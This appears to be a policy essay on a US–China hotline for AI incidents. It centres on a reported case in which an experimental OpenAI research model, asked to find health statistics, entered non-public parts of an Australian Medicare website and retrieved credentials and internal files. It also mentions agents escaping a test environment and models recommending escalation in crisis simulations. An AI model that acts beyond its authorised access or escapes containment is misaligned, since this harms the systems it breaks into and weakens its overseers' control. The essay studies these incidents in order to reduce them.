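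Placing the channel within trade talks exposes it to bargaining. Bessent kept chip controls out of his proposal, but the officials on both sides spend most of their time trading concessions. A Chinese negotiator who wanted lower tariffs could offer to name the channel's staff next month instead of this month, which would be a normal negotiating tactic. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told the Straits Times that farm trade was fairly easy to advance compared with contentious issues like AI and chip controls. He thought both governments might want to start with something easy to build trust. If so, the channel could be delayed for some time while they negotiate farm trade.

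A dispute over chips would be worse than one over tariffs, because it would be about AI itself. The first test came on 16 November, when the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Xi still met Trump three days later, and they discussed AI. This is mildly encouraging, but Xi was hosting an international summit and had good reason to want it to go smoothly, and there was no working channel for him to suspend.

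The more serious danger is that the channel survives and Beijing doesn't use it. In his CNBC interview Bessent said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official in Beijing who heard this would hesitate to report that a Chinese agent had escaped, because the report would give Washington a new argument for more controls. Beijing could stay silent without cancelling a meeting or refusing a call, so outsiders might never learn of the incident.

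Washington could reduce this fear by promising not to cite any notice as grounds for export controls or sanctions, and by keeping notices confidential, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do. American officials would still know what the notices said, and Congress might not feel bound by the promise if it found out. But Beijing only needs to believe that reporting an accident will harm it less than letting Washington discover the accident on its own, which in a case like the ports would happen within hours.

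A dispute over Taiwan could end the arrangement more abruptly than either kind of trade dispute. At the May summit, Xi's side insisted that the United States "must exercise extra caution" over the island, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

So far the two presidents have relied heavily on each other. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." A channel that should outlast them both needs a firmer basis. The Miami meeting, a few weeks before the tariff truce runs out, would be a good occasion to sign a one-page agreement naming one office in each capital, with a telephone number and a promise to acknowledge messages. If the offices still answered test messages after the next tariff increase or chip rule, that would show the channel was somewhat independent of the trade talks that produced it.

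## An AI intrusion worked through with and without a channel

The stopped cranes are hypothetical, but a smaller incident of the same kind happened in June 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Australia, an American ally, responded with a rebuke and an inquiry, but China might have interpreted the same intrusion as espionage.

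### What happened in Australia

The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had asked it to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that the model was supposed to use published figures, had trouble finding them, and took steps that nobody had authorised. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

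Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from documents the government gave to parliament. The model got in around four or five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco, and nobody noticed. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI began checking billions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. By 12 August its security team had recorded the Australian intrusion, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

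The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the message the following afternoon, a Friday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that first message, but the agency did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said the government had not been confident it knew what the model had been doing until a technical briefing that day.

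The briefing came 96 days after the intrusion. For about the first 55 days, nobody knew anything had happened. For another 29, OpenAI knew but Australia did not. Australia then had the email for 12 days before it understood what the model had done.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It admitted in its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it should have responded better. The Australian government has since accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this does not yet oblige any company to report.

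### The same intrusion in China, with no channel

This example is hypothetical. Suppose the question had been about skin medicines in Guangdong, and the model had entered a health statistics service run by the Chinese government.

If Chinese security staff noticed the intruder in June, they would see an apparently American program reading internal files in a government system and collecting credentials. The program would be trying to find out how much Guangdong spends on eczema cream, but nobody in Beijing would guess that, and American spies would be the obvious suspects.

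Beijing could complain to the American embassy. The State Department would ask the intelligence agencies, which would truthfully answer that they were not involved, and Washington would deny the accusation. Chinese officials would learn little from the denial, because Washington would deny a real operation too. Then in August OpenAI would find the intrusion in its records. Washington would have to explain that its denial had been honest but that the intruder was American, and few people in Beijing would believe this explanation.

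If China noticed nothing, OpenAI would have to decide whether to tell anyone, and it would be tempted to stay silent. Even in Australia, the prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges. In the Chinese case, OpenAI's lawyers would also worry about employees who travelled to China, and about members of Congress accusing the company of helping Beijing repair its defences.

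The company might go to CAISI, the American government's main contact with AI developers. But no American official would clearly be responsible for telling China, and an intelligence agency might prefer to leave the flaw open for its own use. If Washington decided to send a message, a diplomat would take a note to the Chinese foreign ministry, whose staff would have to find the right agency and wait for instructions before replying. Meanwhile, Washington would not know whether Beijing was investigating, was angry or had lost the note.

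### The same intrusion with a channel

Now suppose that each government has a staffed office, a standard form, and a rule that staff confirm receipt within an hour.

| Stage | Without a channel | With a channel | Where delay or silence could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | China sees an unexplained intruder, or nobody sees anything | The same | Nobody is watching the server |
| Company | OpenAI finds the intrusion in August | If China asks, OpenAI knows what to look for in June | The company keeps quiet |
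| Home government | No agency is clearly in charge | A named office is in charge | Intelligence agencies object to a message |
| Message | A diplomat drafts a note | A duty officer fills in a form | Lawyers hold back the useful details |
| Receipt | The foreign ministry looks for the right agency | A duty officer confirms receipt | Beijing has ordered its staff not to answer |
| Decision | Leaders guess at the motive | Leaders have technical facts to weigh | They do not believe them |

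The channel would help most if China had noticed the intruder. China's duty officer could send Washington the time of the intrusion and the network addresses involved, and CAISI could pass these to the few American companies that run agents on a large scale. OpenAI could then look for one connection at a known time, which is much easier than searching billions of runs for anything odd. It might find the answer within days. In the meantime, Washington could reply "we are checking" instead of issuing a denial it might later have to withdraw.

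But Australia noticed nothing until the company wrote. Even a perfect government channel could have saved at most the last 12 of the 96 days. The other 84 passed inside OpenAI, and only better monitoring and a duty to report would have shortened that delay.

### How much a message should change the victim's mind

Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a message would help. If 100 intrusions look the same to China, and 50 are accidents and 50 are American attacks, the chance that any one of them was an accident is 50% before a message arrives.

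Suppose that Washington sends a message calling the intrusion an accident in 90% of real accidents and also in 60% of attacks, because a government caught spying has a reason to lie. Across 50 accidents and 50 attacks, China would receive 45 true messages and 30 false ones, so receiving a message would raise the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

The other cases work the same way. China counts how many accidents and how many attacks would have led to what it sees, then divides the accidents by the total.

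| What China receives | Out of 50 accidents | Out of 50 attacks | Chance that it was an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare message that it was an accident | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Technical detail that China can check | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Silence, when Washington usually sends a message | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Silence, when Washington is habitually silent | 35 | 40 | 47% |

The figures for technical detail assume that Washington would supply it in 80% of accidents and 10% of attacks. After an accident, Washington would send detail a little less often than a bare message, because a company may have lost its records or may refuse to hand them over. It would send detail far less often after an attack, because detail is hard to invent, so receiving it raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident to 89%.

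In the third case, Washington usually sends a message. It stays silent after only 10% of accidents but 40% of attacks, so silence is suspicious. In the last case, Washington stays silent after 70% of accidents and 80% of attacks, and China learns almost nothing from the silence.

The message is informative only to the extent that an honest sender is more likely than a liar to send it. A call from the president would be little more credible than a duty officer's bare message, because a president can also lie. The two governments would therefore gain more from a message form that requires details the other side can check than from a faster line or one between more senior officials.

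Regular replies make silence informative, but they can also make it misleading. After a few years of prompt answers, an innocent government that took two days to find out what had happened would look guilty. It could prevent this by quickly confirming that it had received the message. For the ports, the last line of the table is closer to the truth. China has left enough calls unanswered, for reasons unrelated to guilt, that Washington should not conclude much from another silence.

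The result also depends on China's starting estimate. If relations were so bad that China initially put the chance of an accident at 20%, a bare message would raise that estimate only to 27%, while checkable detail would raise it to 67%. Bare assurances would therefore be least persuasive when relations are bad, which is also when a mistake is most dangerous.

### Details that an attacker would not send

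The 10% in the calculation depends on which details the form requires. Network addresses and connection times are weak evidence that an intrusion was an accident, because an American spy agency that had broken into the Chinese service would have the same addresses and times, and they would match China's logs.

Disclosing the flaw that the intruder used is better evidence. OpenAI lost nothing by telling Australia about the flaw because it did not want to go back in, whereas a spy agency would be giving up its access. The evidence is strongest when the victim has not noticed the intrusion, since a spy whom China has already caught has probably lost the access anyway.

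The model's record of its own run would also help, because it would show the question about skin medicines and each step that followed. An intelligence agency could forge that record, but would find it harder to forge a trail across several countries. OpenAI's agents had looked for health and crime statistics on the websites of three other Australian agencies, and Chinese officials could ask other governments whether they had received similar notices. An agent that moves from site to site looking for statistics does not behave much like a spy, although a careful spy could imitate that behavior.

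If attackers learned to supply convincing detail in 40% of cases, such detail would raise the probability that the intrusion was an accident to only 67%, instead of 89%. Engineers on both sides would have to revise the form as forgeries improved.

### When the first assurance is wrong

OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eighteen days later, it listed credentials in its public statement among the things the model had retrieved. The company was probably not lying in the email, since it disclosed the retrieval itself. But for those eighteen days, Services Australia had a reassurance that was partly wrong.

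In the Chinese case, a duty officer in Beijing would have passed the first version up to the leadership. The correction would make that officer look foolish or complicit, and hawks there would cite it as proof that the Americans had lied from the start. More corrections would probably follow. After its apology, OpenAI told New South Wales officials on 1 October that a model had also obtained unpublished fire statistics from a state agency, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

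The form should make it easy to say what isn't yet known. "Not yet checked" would have been a better answer about the credentials than "no evidence", which readers tend to take to mean "no". Each notice could also give the date of the next update, so that a correction arrives when the other side expects one.

A government can also pass on a company's lie in good faith, as Beijing might if the company in Shenzhen falsely blamed hackers for the stopped cranes. Beijing would do better to send only the company's raw records, not its conclusions, because American engineers could then spot the mistake without accusing the Chinese government of anything.

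### What a notice gives away

The most convincing details are often the most secret. A full record of the model's run would show Chinese engineers how an unreleased American model plans its work and what it can break into. Describing the flaw would be dangerous if American agencies used the same software and had not yet fixed it. Replies also reveal secrets. If China confirmed that it had seen the intruder at 4:20 a.m., Washington would learn roughly how good Chinese monitoring was.

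The United States and China can keep some secrets out of the channel. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the two countries can cooperate on testing AI for military and crisis use without sharing model weights, source code, classified data or sensitive military workflows. An incident notice would not need any of these either. China could judge the skin-medicine explanation from the question, the time, the list of files and a short extract from the record. If it doubted the extract, its engineers could read the whole record in a closed room and leave without a copy.

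A notice that omits secret details may be little more convincing than a bare claim that the intrusion was an accident. Officials should therefore decide in advance what they are willing to reveal. During an incident, each agency will want to remove the lines that concern it, and nobody may be responsible for making the message convincing.

### Events that are over before anyone calls

The model apparently entered the Australian service and collected its data within about an hour, before dawn, so no duty officer could have interrupted it. Larger incidents could spread even faster. ABC News reports that in an attack OpenAI disclosed in August, its models escaped a test environment and about 700 agents took part.

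Engineers would have to stop such an event themselves. After the Australian incident, OpenAI restricted its research models' access to networks and expanded its monitoring. The victim can disconnect its machines or block traffic from the attacking addresses. Washington and Beijing could agree beforehand that neither will treat emergency blocking as retaliation, so that engineers could act first and officials could explain afterwards. Technical offices could also exchange lists of addresses automatically, as long as blame is not assigned automatically.

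A message can still be useful after the damage is done, because the victim's leaders have yet to decide how to respond. If Washington needed two days to choose between sanctions and a counterattack over the ports, an explanation that arrived after ten hours would be in time, even though the agent had finished its work in one hour. The message therefore has to arrive before the leaders decide, and they usually take much longer than the agent.

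That advantage disappears if the victim's response is automatic. Two automated defence systems could each treat the other's countermeasures as a new attack, and the exchange could be over before either government had confirmed that it had received a message. The Shenzhen promise about human involvement would keep military decisions slow enough for a message through the channel to affect them.

### When the failure is military

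CSIS wants a standing channel for AI incidents in national security, so that leaders can find out whether an apparent signal reflects "official policy, machine error, or malicious manipulation". CSIS gives three examples of what could go wrong, and a channel would help with some much more than others.

An AI model might give its own side a false assessment of an adversary's intentions. Suppose that a Chinese system misreads an American naval exercise as preparation for an attack. Nothing has broken, and the officers who rely on the system do not know that it is wrong. Similar Chinese fears led to General Milley's calls in 2020. The officers could ask Washington whether it was planning an attack, but Washington would say no either way, so by the logic of the calculation its denial would be almost no evidence. The Pentagon would do better to offer something China could observe, such as the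 exercise's schedule and the dates when the ships would return to port.

Decision-support software might also recommend a coercive option, such as a strike, with too much confidence, and commanders might follow the advice. Their order would then be official policy, even though a machine helped to produce it. A message explaining that the software had recommended the strike would not reassure the other country. Testing the software before the armed forces adopt it would be more useful, and CSIS puts such testing ahead of the channel.

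CSIS bases its concern partly on experiments it ran with Scale AI, an American AI company, to compare how models handled foreign policy crises. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as aggressive. In a follow-up study on nuclear decisions, the Chinese model DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios. The three models in the first comparison date from 2024, and labs have long since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Choosing an option in a written scenario is also very different from ordering a missile launch. The results still justify testing, because software that tends to escalate in one crisis will probably do so in the next.

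CSIS's remaining example, in which a third party misuses an autonomous cyber tool, is the closest to the Australian case. If criminals stole such a tool from the PLA and used it against American ports, both governments would want to stop it. But Beijing would have to admit that its military had built the tool and lost it. It might send only a denial, which would look the same as a denial after an attack Beijing had ordered.

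It is also unclear which line these messages would use. A false intelligence assessment involves no crashed machine or hacked network, so it fits neither Godek and Elmgren's plan for physical military failures nor Koh and Elmgren's civilian channel. The two governments could agree that the AI channel's staff will pass any such question to the defence ministry and confirm when they have done so.

Armed forces will rarely hand over the records of a malfunctioning weapon, because these would reveal its sensors and tactics, but they can sometimes act in ways the other side can see. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship by mistake, the Pentagon could ground every other drone of that type in the area and tell the PLA where to look. Chinese radar operators could confirm the grounding within minutes. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do the same, since it would need those drones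 for the next strike.
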